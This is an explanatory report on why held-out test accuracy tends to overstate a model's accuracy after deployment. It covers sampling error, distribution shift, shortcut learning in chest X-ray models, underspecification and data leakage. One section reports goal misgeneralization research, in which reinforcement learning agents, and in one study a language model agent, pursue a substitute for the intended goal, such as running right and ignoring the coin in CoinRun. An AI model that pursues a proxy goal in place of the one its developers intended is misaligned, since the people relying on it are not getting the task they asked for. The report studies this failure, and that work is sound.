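# Why held-out test accuracy overstates accuracy after deployment

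## What does accuracy on a held-out test set estimate?

Held-out test accuracy is the share of correct answers that a machine learning model gives on examples its developers kept out of training. It is the usual measure of a classifier, a program that assigns each input to a category, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. The developers shuffle a collection of labelled examples, which are inputs paired with their right answers, and set part of it aside. They train the model on the rest, then count how often it is right on the part they set aside. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this "one simple trick". A model that scores 90% on the test is usually right less than 90% of the time in use, though people tend to read the score as a forecast of its accuracy there.

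In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) trace the rise of held-out testing to DARPA, the US military's research agency, which had funded much early work on artificial intelligence and received far less than the researchers had promised. In the late 1980s, the agency moved to concrete problems with public training data and judged entries on data that nobody had trained on. The original purpose was to give the agency a basis for funding decisions, not to forecast performance. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that conclusions reaching beyond the benchmark's own data need further assumptions, which somebody has to state and defend.

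### Distributions, samples and splits

A distribution assigns a probability to every possible example. An example is a pair (x, y), where x is the input and y the correct label. In an illustration from *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018), x is a set of measurements such as a patient's blood pressure, and y is "healthy" or "disease". Some blood pressures are common and others rare, and at each level a certain share of patients is ill. Together, these frequencies make up the distribution. P denotes the training distribution, the process that generated the training examples. Nobody observes P directly. A hospital, for example, has only the records of a few thousand patients.

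Examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when each is drawn separately from the same distribution. Hospital records can violate both conditions. If the hospital replaces its blood pressure monitors halfway through the study, the earlier and later records no longer share a distribution. If one patient appears five times, the five records are not independent, because you can infer a good deal about the other four from the first.

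A random split shuffles one dataset and sets a fraction aside for testing. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, gives a third as the typical fraction, and a tenth for fairly large datasets. If the whole dataset is i.i.d. from P, then so is each part, and the two parts are independent of each other. Many developers also hold out a validation set for choosing between models or settings. They keep it apart from the test set because the winning candidate owes some of its lead to luck on the examples used to choose it. The test set is for measurement only, and Raschka advises using it once. Hardt remarks that machine learning researchers instead put test sets on the internet, although statisticians had prescribed keeping them locked away.

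### Why the score is right on average

The in-distribution accuracy of a finished model f, written A(P), is the probability that f(x) = y for a new example (x, y) drawn from the distribution P. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, A(P) is the model's expected score, which is its average over an unlimited number of examples from P.

The developers have only a test set S of n examples. Let c₁ be 1 if the model is right on the first test example and 0 if it is wrong, and likewise for the others up to cₙ. The test accuracy is

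A(S) = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

If each test example comes from P, and the model never depended on any of them, then each c has the expected value A(P). Expected values add, so

E[A(S)] = (A(P) + A(P) + … + A(P)) / n = A(P)

Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. Over many imaginary test sets the scores would average out at exactly A(P).

The derivation needs both conditions, but the second is easier to break without noticing. Suppose f is a lookup table that stores every test example with its answer. It scores 100% on S whatever A(P) is, because each c is 1 by construction. Accuracy on the training set has a milder form of the same defect, which is the reason for holding data out. The proof of the hold-out bound in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) therefore fixes a particular classifier before treating its errors on the test examples as i.i.d.

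The derivation does not require the test examples to be independent of one another, because expected values add whether or not the examples are related. Independence does affect how far a single score can fall from A(P). Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore list three conditions that together are sufficient for inferring A(P) from the score: the test data are independent of the model, they are i.i.d., and there are enough of them. Weaker versions of each condition can suffice, but the error margins are then wider.

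Test accuracy also describes only one fitted model. Developers often retrain on the whole dataset after testing, so the model they deploy has seen more data than the one they tested, and the test accuracy is then probably a little too low. In Raschka's repeated random splits of a small dataset of iris flowers, a simple classifier averaged 95% accuracy when trained on half the flowers and 96% when trained on nine tenths. This effect is in the opposite direction to the usual overstatement, and it fades once more data no longer improves the model.

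### How far one score can stray

Nobody has many test sets to average over, and accuracy on a single one includes sampling noise, the variation that comes only from having a finite sample. Raschka, for example, randomly split 150 irises, fifty from each of three species, and got a test set of fifty with 12, 22 and 16 flowers from the respective species. A classifier that is especially good at recognizing the second species would look more accurate on this test set than it is.

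The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For accuracy it is the square root of A(P) × (1 − A(P)) / n, where in practice the observed score replaces A(P), which is unknown. A score of 90% on 1,000 test examples has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 1.9 points, so the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 88.1% to 91.9%. Intervals built this way contain A(P) for about 95% of test sets.

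The word "roughly" covers an approximation, because the factor 1.96 treats the score as normally distributed. Hoeffding's inequality does without it. For independent outcomes between 0 and 1, the probability that the average misses its expected value by t or more is at most 2 × exp(−2nt²), at any sample size. Setting that to 5% and solving for t gives √(ln 40 / 2n), which for 1,000 examples is 4.3 points. The guarantee is so much looser because it has to hold whatever the model's true accuracy is, including 50%, where right and wrong answers vary the most. Here are both margins, in percentage points, for a model with a score of 90%:

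| Test examples | Standard error | 95% interval, normal approximation | 95% guarantee, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | ±5.9 | ±13.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | ±1.9 | ±4.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | ±0.6 | ±1.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.09 | ±0.2 | ±0.4 |

All of these figures assume independent test examples. If the 1,000 examples instead come in 200 groups of five, and the model always gets all five right or all five wrong, the test set provides only 200 independent results, and the standard error rises from 0.95 to 2.1 points. For this reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper on testing language models, computes the standard error differently for questions that were "drawn together". It also recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error next to every score.

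The same paper models the questions in a test as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population of questions, which is P. This assumption is easy to leave unstated. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for chance in which questions the test contains. As NIST notes in *New Report*, its announcement of the work, two language models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A forecast requires at least generalized accuracy, and even that covers only questions similar to the ones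 in the test.

### The distribution that is missing

Let Q be the deployment distribution, the process that generates the examples a model receives in use, and let A(Q) be the model's accuracy on it. The derivation above and the formulas for the standard error and Hoeffding's bound involve only P. Predicting accuracy after deployment therefore requires another assumption, that A(Q) equals A(P). This assumption holds if P and Q are the same distribution. It can also hold when they differ, for instance if they differ only in ways that don't affect the model's mistakes. Held-out data from P cannot test the assumption, because it also depends on Q.

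Kouw and Loog describe blood pressure data that come mostly from older patients. A system trained on these data might treat a reading as normal when it signals danger in a younger person. In an invented example, a model is right for 95% of older patients and 70% of younger ones, and 80% of the patients in the dataset are older. A(P) is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70%, or 90%. If a clinic where only 30% of patients are older adopts the model, A(Q) is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 70%, or 77.5%, even though the model is the same and the testing contained no errors.

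A bigger test set does not close the gap between test accuracy and the model's 77.5% accuracy at the clinic. With 1,000 test patients the 95% interval runs from 88.1% to 91.9%, and with 100,000 it runs from 89.8% to 90.2%. Both intervals lie far above 77.5% because they estimate accuracy on the population the test patients came from. If anything, the larger test is more misleading, since its margin of 0.2 points can be mistaken for precision about the clinic. Test accuracy can also understate accuracy after deployment, since the same model would be right 95% of the time on a ward with only older patients.

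### Splitting the difference into parts

The deployment gap is held-out accuracy minus accuracy on deployment data. Distribution shift, meaning any difference between P and Q, is one contributor among several, and a formula from Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, keeps them apart. The paper's subject is two well-known collections of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its authors built a new test set for each by following the original recipe as closely as they could, and every model they tried was less accurate on the new pictures. To find out why, they wrote the difference in error rates between the old test set S and the new one S′ as a sum. With D for the distribution behind the old set and D′ for the one behind the new:

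err(S) − err(S′) = (err(S) − err(D)) + (err(D) − err(D′)) + (err(D′) − err(S′))

The inner quantities cancel, so the equation holds for any model and any data. Recht and colleagues call the first bracket the adaptivity gap. It measures how far the old test error understates the true error because researchers tuned their models on that test set. The second is the distribution gap, the systematic difference between the two ways of collecting pictures, which would include any tendency of the new procedure to pick harder ones. The third is sampling error in the new test set. For 10,000 images, they put this at no more than about one percentage point either way at 95% confidence, and two points at 99.99%, which was too small to explain the drops they saw.

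This formula needs only small changes to apply to deployment. Accuracy is one minus error, so every sign flips, and a positive term now means that the test overstated the model's accuracy. P replaces D, Q replaces D′, and T, a labelled sample of deployment data, replaces S′.

One more term is worth having. Leakage is information about test examples reaching the model through the training data, as when scans of one patient land on both sides of a random split. In the three-part version it would sit unnoticed inside the adaptivity gap, although the cause and the cure are different. So let A(H) be the model's accuracy on an endless supply of further examples held out in the same way as S, with the same overlap with the training data, which nobody used to choose the model. Without leakage, A(H) equals A(P). The full formula is

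A(S) − A(T) = (A(S) − A(H)) + (A(H) − A(P)) + (A(P) − A(Q)) + (A(Q) − A(T))

In another version of the clinic example, also with invented figures, the developers reported 94% accuracy after trying many settings against the test set. Untouched data from the same split would have given 93.2%, and the clinic found 78.3% when it checked a sample of its own patients.

| Term | Where it comes from | Clinic example, in points | What shrinks it |
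|---|---|---|---|
| A(S) − A(H) | adaptivity (plus the sampling noise in S) | 94.0 − 93.2 = 0.8 | a fresh test set, or a larger one |
| A(H) − A(P) | leakage | 93.2 − 90.0 = 3.2 | a split that keeps each patient on one side |
| A(P) − A(Q) | distribution gap | 90.0 − 77.5 = 12.5 | test data closer to Q |
| A(Q) − A(T) | sampling noise in T | 77.5 − 78.3 = −0.8 | more labelled deployment data |

The terms add up to the observed 15.7 points. Adaptivity and leakage mostly raise the score, the distribution gap can be positive or negative, and the noise in T averages to zero.

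In a real case, nobody would know the middle values in this table. The clinic would know only the 94% and the 78.3%, and before deployment the developers would know only the 94%. Recht and colleagues likewise could not tell the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap with a single model. They got further by measuring many models from a decade of research. They reasoned that if the adaptivity gap was the main cause, it should grow in later models, which had gone through more tuning against the same test set.

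## Why is a model usually less accurate on deployment data?

No matter how carefully developers test on data from P, the deployment gap still includes the distribution gap, A(P) − A(Q). This gap can be negative but is usually positive, mainly because the developers fitted the model to P.

### What can change between P and Q

The product rule splits p(x, y), the probability of an example, into two factors, in either of two ways:

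p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

Here p(x) is how common an input is, and p(y | x) is how often the label y is right for that input. p(y) is how common a label is, and p(x | y) is how often examples with that label look like x. Researchers name the simple kinds of distribution shift after the factor that changes.

Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same. Kouw and Loog illustrate it with a survey that asks people on a city's main square whether the city is overpopulated. Most people there live in the centre and say yes. Residents further out would say no, but few of them are surveyed. A model trained on this survey to predict opinion from place of residence would be applied to a different mix of residents in the city as a whole, although opinions at any given address would be the same.

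Label shift, which Kouw and Loog call prior shift, is a change in p(y) while p(x | y) stays the same. Their example is a new maintenance policy that makes faults rarer. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of faulty machines rattle and 10% of fault-free ones do, and that a classifier reports a fault whenever it detects a rattle. If 20% of machines are faulty, the classifier is 88% accurate, and two thirds of its alarms are real. If the new policy cuts faults to 2%, accuracy rises to 89.8%, but only 14% of the alarms are real. These types of shift can overlap, since p(y | x) changes here too: the chance that a rattling machine is faulty falls from 67% to 14%.

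Concept shift is a change in p(y | x) while p(x) stays the same. Kouw and Loog describe a model that uses a flu patient's age and health to predict complications. If doctors later count more outcomes as complications, the same patient can get a different label. Kouw and Loog note that developers can correct for the other two types of shift without labelled data from both distributions, but cannot adapt to concept shift without labelled deployment data.

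The most common type depends on the kind of data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), covariate shift is more common in pictures, because people label different pictures consistently, while changes in p(y | x) are more common in tables, because tables lack variables that matter. For example, two people with the same age and schooling can have different chances of a job in two states because of local conditions missing from the table. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites evidence that concept shift was the main cause of lost performance across a wide range of measured cases.

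Most real shifts are mixtures. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, worked out how to divide a drop between the causes. Their running example is a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. It was right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and for 61% in Maryland. The difficulty is that the two states can be compared only for kinds of people who live in both. Cai and colleagues therefore construct a shared distribution S, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both places. Let R_P(x) be the model's error rate on people with characteristics x in West Virginia, and R_Q(x) the same in Maryland. With E_S for an average over S, and E_P and E_Q for averages over the two states,

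err(Q) − err(P) = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

In the middle bracket, the people stay the same and only the state changes, so it measures the change in p(y | x). If it is large, the developers need Maryland labels or extra variables that make the relationship between x and y the same in both states. The first bracket is large if Maryland has more of the people who were already hard to predict in West Virginia, in which case giving those people more weight in training may be enough. The last bracket is large if the model does badly on people who are common in Maryland and rare in West Virginia, and the remedy is to collect data on them. Cai and colleagues concede that the way covariate shift is divided between the first and last brackets is somewhat arbitrary.

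The average drop in accuracy can also hide much larger drops in some subgroups. *"Who experiences large model decay and why?"* (2025) presents a method that searches for these subgroups and then checks whether a change in the inputs or in the outcomes explains the loss.

### Changed proportions move accuracy both ways

The simplest covariate shift changes only the mix of easy and hard cases, as at the clinic with fewer older patients. If a model is right on 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, and a share e of the cases is easy, its accuracy is

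0.95 × e + 0.60 × (1 − e) = 0.60 + 0.35 × e

If 90% of the test cases are easy, the model's test accuracy is 91.5%. Its deployment accuracy is 77.5%, or 14 points lower, if half of the deployment cases are easy, and 95%, or 3.5 points higher, if all of them are.

This arithmetic does not favour a drop, because swapping the two mixes would turn the drop into an equal rise. But if 90% of the test cases are easy, a change in the mix can raise accuracy by at most 3.5 points and lower it by as much as 31.5. Developers who gather whatever examples are plentiful and clearly labelled will tend to start with a high score, which has more room to fall than to rise.

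In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang (2025) estimated how likely each patient was to have a condition before the X-ray was taken. Chest X-ray models did worse on the high-risk patients, and Wang concluded that these patients' images are fundamentally harder to classify. A clinic that X-rays mostly high-risk patients should therefore expect a model to score below its average.

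### Why the gap is positive on average

A short inequality explains why a drop is the normal case even when neither distribution is harder than the other. Let H be a class of models, such as all neural networks of one design. Let h_P be the model in H with the lowest error on P, and h_Q the model in H with the lowest error on Q. Each has a transfer gap, which is its error on the other distribution minus the error on its own:

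gap(P→Q) = err_Q(h_P) − err_P(h_P)

gap(Q→P) = err_P(h_Q) − err_Q(h_Q)

Adding the two lines and regrouping by distribution gives

gap(P→Q) + gap(Q→P) = [err_Q(h_P) − err_Q(h_Q)] + [err_P(h_Q) − err_P(h_P)]

Each bracket now compares two models on the same distribution. The first bracket is at least zero because no model in H has lower error on Q than h_Q. The second is also at least zero, since h_P has the lowest error on P of any model in H. The two transfer gaps therefore sum to at least zero. Each bracket is called an excess risk, the amount by which a model's error exceeds that of the best model in H.

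Either gap alone may be negative. Suppose hospital P has difficult patients and hospital Q has easy ones. The best model for P errs on 20% of P's patients and 12% of Q's, so its gap is −8 points. The best model for Q errs on 5% of Q's patients and 30% of P's, so its gap is +25 points. The gaps sum to 17 points, which is the 7 points of extra error from using P's model at Q instead of Q's own, plus the 10 points from using Q's model at P. The difficulty of each hospital's patients cancels out of the sum, leaving only the extra error from using each model at the other hospital.

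So if you tossed a coin to decide which of the two distributions to train on, you would expect accuracy to drop on the other one, or at best stay the same. The same holds for any number of hospitals. If each trains its own best model and tests it at all the others, the average drop in accuracy over all pairs cannot be negative.

The inequality holds for any type of shift, provided that both models come from the same class, the same measure of error applies throughout, and each model is the best in the class on its own distribution. Real training only approximates the last condition. If the two models miss the best possible error on their own distributions by a and b, the sum can fall as low as −(a + b). A model trained on very little data could therefore make the sum negative, because it might do badly on its own distribution and better on an easier one. The inequality also allows accuracy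 to rise after deployment if a developer deliberately trains on the harder distribution.

A theorem in *How does the Combined Risk Affect the Performance of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) leads to a sharper version. Let λ be the combined risk, the lowest total error that any one model in H can reach on P and Q together, and let δ be err_P(h_P) + err_Q(h_Q), the total error of the two specialists, each on its own distribution. Each specialist's errors on P and Q add up to at least λ, so all four errors add up to at least 2λ. The sum of the gaps is the four errors minus 2δ, so it is at least 2(λ − δ). If λ > δ, meaning that no single model in H can match the specialists' total error, accuracy must drop in at least one direction, from P to Q or from Q to P.

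Even if one model could be accurate on both P and the deployment data, the developers might not find it, because they choose among models by their accuracy on P. Another model may score higher on P, or several may tie.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in deployment. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many of deep learning's failures result from models learning shortcuts. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a common example, in which a model trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand may label any animal on grass a cow.

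Suppose a classifier can use two features to answer a yes-or-no question. One, the stable feature, gives the right answer 75% of the time everywhere. The other, the shortcut, gives the right answer 95% of the time in the training data but only 50% of the time in deployment.

| Model relies on | Held-out accuracy | Deployment accuracy | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable feature | 75% | 75% | 0 |
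| Shortcut | 95% | 50% | 45 |

A developer who compares the two models on held-out data will choose the one that relies on the shortcut, and that model will be 25 points less accurate after deployment.

Giving the model both features does not help. If the two features err independently, the shortcut is right in 86% of the training examples where they disagree. The most accurate rule is therefore to always follow the shortcut, and the stable feature adds nothing to the held-out score. The developers could mix deployment data into the training and test sets, but the shortcut's accuracy on the mixture stays above 75% until deployment data make up more than 44% of it. If the stable feature were perfectly reliable, any example where the shortcut failed would make the shortcut the less accurate of the two.

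Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed how a shortcut of this kind works in medicine. They rebuilt *CheXNet* (2017), a neural network whose developers had reported that it detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average radiologist. They used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and Indiana University's network. At NIH and Mount Sinai they kept each patient's images on one side of the split, so leakage between a patient's scans cannot explain the results.

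Zech and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The NIH model scored 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The Mount Sinai model scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.717 at NIH. These drops of 0.055 and 0.085 add up to 0.140. Comparing the two models at each hospital, as in the inequality, gives the same total, with the local model ahead by 0.107 at Mount Sinai and by 0.033 at NIH. Neither model did clearly worse in Indiana, but only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, so a moderate drop could have gone unnoticed.

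A third model, trained on NIH and Mount Sinai data together, had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out patients from the two systems, but only 0.733 on the NIH patients alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone, about the same as the single-hospital models. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so recognizing the hospital could help a model predict who was ill. When Zech and colleagues ranked patients by hospital alone, without using the X-rays, the AUC was 0.861. In Indiana, where the hospital cue didn't help, the combined model's AUC was 0.815.

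A network trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To test whether the pneumonia model used the hospital as a cue, Zech and colleagues varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system and each with 5% pneumonia overall, and changed only how the cases were divided between the two systems.

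| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on held-out patients | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the model did better on held-out patients and tended to do worse in Indiana. When the diagnosis was equally common at each hospital, the gap between the two results nearly disappeared. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the other differences between the hospitals were the same in all five sets.

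Staying within one hospital might not avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish inpatient X-rays from emergency department X-rays with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The researchers learned only later that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the system stored the emergency images with inverted colours.

Testing a model at a new hospital does not expose every shortcut either. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube, and a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) examines this shortcut in MedCLIP, a model that links X-rays to text. Zech and colleagues pointed out that a model relying on the tube may do well at every hospital that treats patients the same way and still be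 of little use in an emergency department, where patients do not have a tube yet.

Later tests with chest X-rays have mostly given similar results. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers trained several network designs on each of several public collections and tested them on the others. Results on the outside collections were consistently poor, and the size of the drop depended more on the pair of collections than on the design. *RoentMod* (2025) altered healthy X-rays so that they showed a single disease. This also changed the predicted probability of unrelated diseases in every model tested. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the prediction for hernia. Two foundation models, which are large models trained for general use, had the same weakness. General-purpose systems that answer questions about images have another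 form of this weakness. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), researchers at Microsoft describe leading models that gave correct answers to medical questions after the image was removed.

Performance can also rise at a new site. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH data and tested them on data from Stanford and Hanoi. For one network, the average AUC fell from 0.857 on NIH data to 0.824 at Stanford, but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. The NIH figures differ because each comparison covers only the findings that both sites labelled. Chapagai and colleagues think the rise reflects cleaner labels, since five radiologists agreed on each label in Hanoi, whereas software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports. Zech and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a model trained on noisy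 labels might well do better on a carefully labelled outside set.

A good AUC did not guarantee good decisions, because decisions also depend on the threshold, the score above which the model reports a finding. With the threshold chosen at NIH, the same network caught 42.4% of the cases of fluid in the lungs at NIH and 0.8% at Stanford, even though it still ranked the Stanford patients well.

### When two goals fit the training data equally well

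In the shortcut example, the worse model scored higher on held-out data. In other cases the models tie, and something other than the score decides which one the developers get. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced such cases on purpose in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. One of their environments was CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin.

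In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Fetching the coin and running to the right therefore earned the same reward on every level, and would have done so on any number of held-out levels of the same kind. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, to distinguish it from the more familiar failure in which an agent in a new setting can no longer do anything sensible.

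The rule "run to the wall" would also have fitted the training levels, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to find out which rule the agent had learned. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, had given its highest values to positions just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

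Agents learned substitutes in other games too. An agent that always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze during training went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another agent was rewarded for using keys to open chests, and trained with few keys and many chests. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them, although it could use only half.

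How often the agent gets the coin is a misleading measure of this failure, because an agent running right sometimes hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up by other researchers, the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels with random coin positions, and an agent that couldn't see the coin got it in 55.50%. Nearly all of the standard agent's success was therefore accidental, and the small difference between the two may only mean that it was better at dodging.

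In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues made agents much better at pursuing the coin by placing it at random in just 2% of the training levels. So few levels are enough because the coin is a perfectly reliable guide to the reward, so every level where running to the right misses the coin is evidence against that strategy. But random placement in 2% of test levels would barely change the test score. If an agent that ignores the coin misses it in about 45% of the random levels, as in the follow-up, it loses about 0.9 points on a held-out set where 2% of levels are random, and about 45 points in a deployment where all of them are.

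Training data can be varied enough without covering everything that occurs in use. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication by other researchers, agents that trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere. The maze agents needed more variety. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner, the agents kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

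*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the tie formally. It classifies levels by whether they distinguish the true goal from its substitute. The dangerous shift is from a training distribution with a small share α of distinguishing levels to a deployment distribution with a larger share β. The risk is greatest when α is close to zero, and the harm is greatest when β is close to one. Language model agents can also be drawn to a substitute. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent in a grid world fetched a key and opened a door every time the task required it, but an object that looked like a goal and carried no reward also influenced its path. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

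### Equally accurate models that differ in use

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when developers repeat an ordinary training procedure without changing anything important. They call a procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with equally strong held-out performance.

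Two epidemic models can fit the same early case counts and predict different peaks. In the standard model of an outbreak, each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days, so early on the number of cases grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day. This rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.4 and D = 5. Both versions therefore fit the early case counts equally well, including early days held out at random for testing. But the first predicts that about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 15%.

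D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the network's starting values and the order of the training examples. All fifty classified about 75.9% of the ImageNet test pictures correctly. The researchers then ran stress tests, which check for a particular property the model should have, such as the ability to recognize a degraded picture. On some of these tests, the networks' accuracy varied far more than on the ordinary test.

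The same thing happened with more important models. Networks that graded retina photographs from familiar cameras equally well differed in accuracy on a type of camera missing from the training data. Networks that classified skin conditions differed in how well they worked across skin types. Copies of the language model BERT trained with different random seeds also performed differently on stress tests.

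D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the held-out test and the application have conflicting requirements. The shortcut example is structural, because the model that is best in use scores 20 points lower on held-out data. With underspecification, the training procedure can produce a model that does well in use without scoring any lower on the held-out set, but the developers cannot identify that model by its score. If they train once and deploy the result, they are in effect choosing a model at random.

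When two rules work equally well on the training distribution, a model will tend to learn the easier one, whether or not it holds elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes for the intended goal that are easier to learn because they depend on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback. For example, running right is simpler than spotting a coin, and agents collect keys more often than they open chests.

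## How can the way data are split make the score too high?

Even when P and Q are the same, a model can be less accurate after deployment than its held-out score, because that score can overestimate A(P). In the formula for the deployment gap, the overestimate is the sum of A(H) − A(P), which is leakage, and A(S) − A(H), which comes mostly from choosing models by their test scores. The size of each term depends on how the developers divide the data and how often they use the held-out part.

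### Related examples on both sides of the split

A random split can put related examples in both the training set and the test set. Repeat scans of one patient are related, as are overlapping windows cut from a long heart recording. Neighbouring squares on a map usually hold similar forest, and picture collections often contain near-duplicates, such as the same photo in two sizes. If some of a patient's scans are in the training set, the model can get the scans in the test set right by recognizing the patient, which doesn't help with new patients.

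A few related examples per group are enough to affect most of the test set. Suppose a random 80% of the scans go to training. If every patient has two scans, the patient's other scan is in the training set for 80% of the test scans. If every patient has five, at least one of the other four is in the training set for 99.8% of the test scans (1 − 0.2⁴). The same split also affects overlapping windows. If each window is ten seconds long and a new one starts every five seconds, each half of a window also appears in a neighbouring window. For 64% of the test windows (0.8 × 0.8), both neighbours are in the training set, so the model has already trained on every second of the signal in those windows.

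Let s be the share of test examples with a relative in the training set, and A_rel the model's accuracy on them. Then

A(H) = s × A_rel + (1 − s) × A(P)

The clinic's 3.2 points of leakage could have arisen this way. With two records per patient, s is 0.8. If the model is right on 94% of the records whose partner it trained on and 90% of the others, A(H) is 0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 90% = 93.2%, which is 3.2 points above 90%. Splitting by patient brings s to zero, but collecting more patients with two records each doesn't change it.

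### Leakage in published research

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects 22 papers from 17 scientific fields that reported errors in their own field's use of machine learning. The errors affected 294 studies in total, and every field had cases of leakage. The collection is not evidence of how common leakage is in science as a whole, because it includes only papers that found problems. Kapoor and Narayanan consider 294 a lower bound, because most of the 22 papers checked only the text of the studies and not the code.

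They sorted the errors into eight types:

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | The developers test on the training examples |
| Preprocessing before the split | They copy rare cases to balance the dataset, then split it, and copies land on both sides |
| Feature selection before the split | They keep the variables that predict best on all the data, including the test examples |
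| Duplicates | The same record is in both sets |
| Illegitimate feature | A model predicts high blood pressure from the use of blood pressure drugs |
| Data from the future | The training set contains later dates than the test set |
| Dependent examples | Tissue images from one patient are in both sets |
| Unrepresentative test set | A study of autism leaves out the borderline cases |

In this report's terms, the last type belongs to the distribution gap, since no information about the test examples reaches the model. Kapoor and Narayanan also don't count dependent examples as an error when the claim is about data with the same dependence, so a model that will only follow a hospital's existing patients can fairly be tested on those patients.

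Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined research on predicting civil wars to see how much leakage can change a conclusion. They found 12 papers that tested their predictions on held-out data and shared all their code and data. Four of these claimed that complex models, such as random forests (large collections of decision trees that vote), did better than logistic regression, a much older method that adds up weighted factors. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors only in those four, and all the errors were leakage. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers, and in the fourth their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

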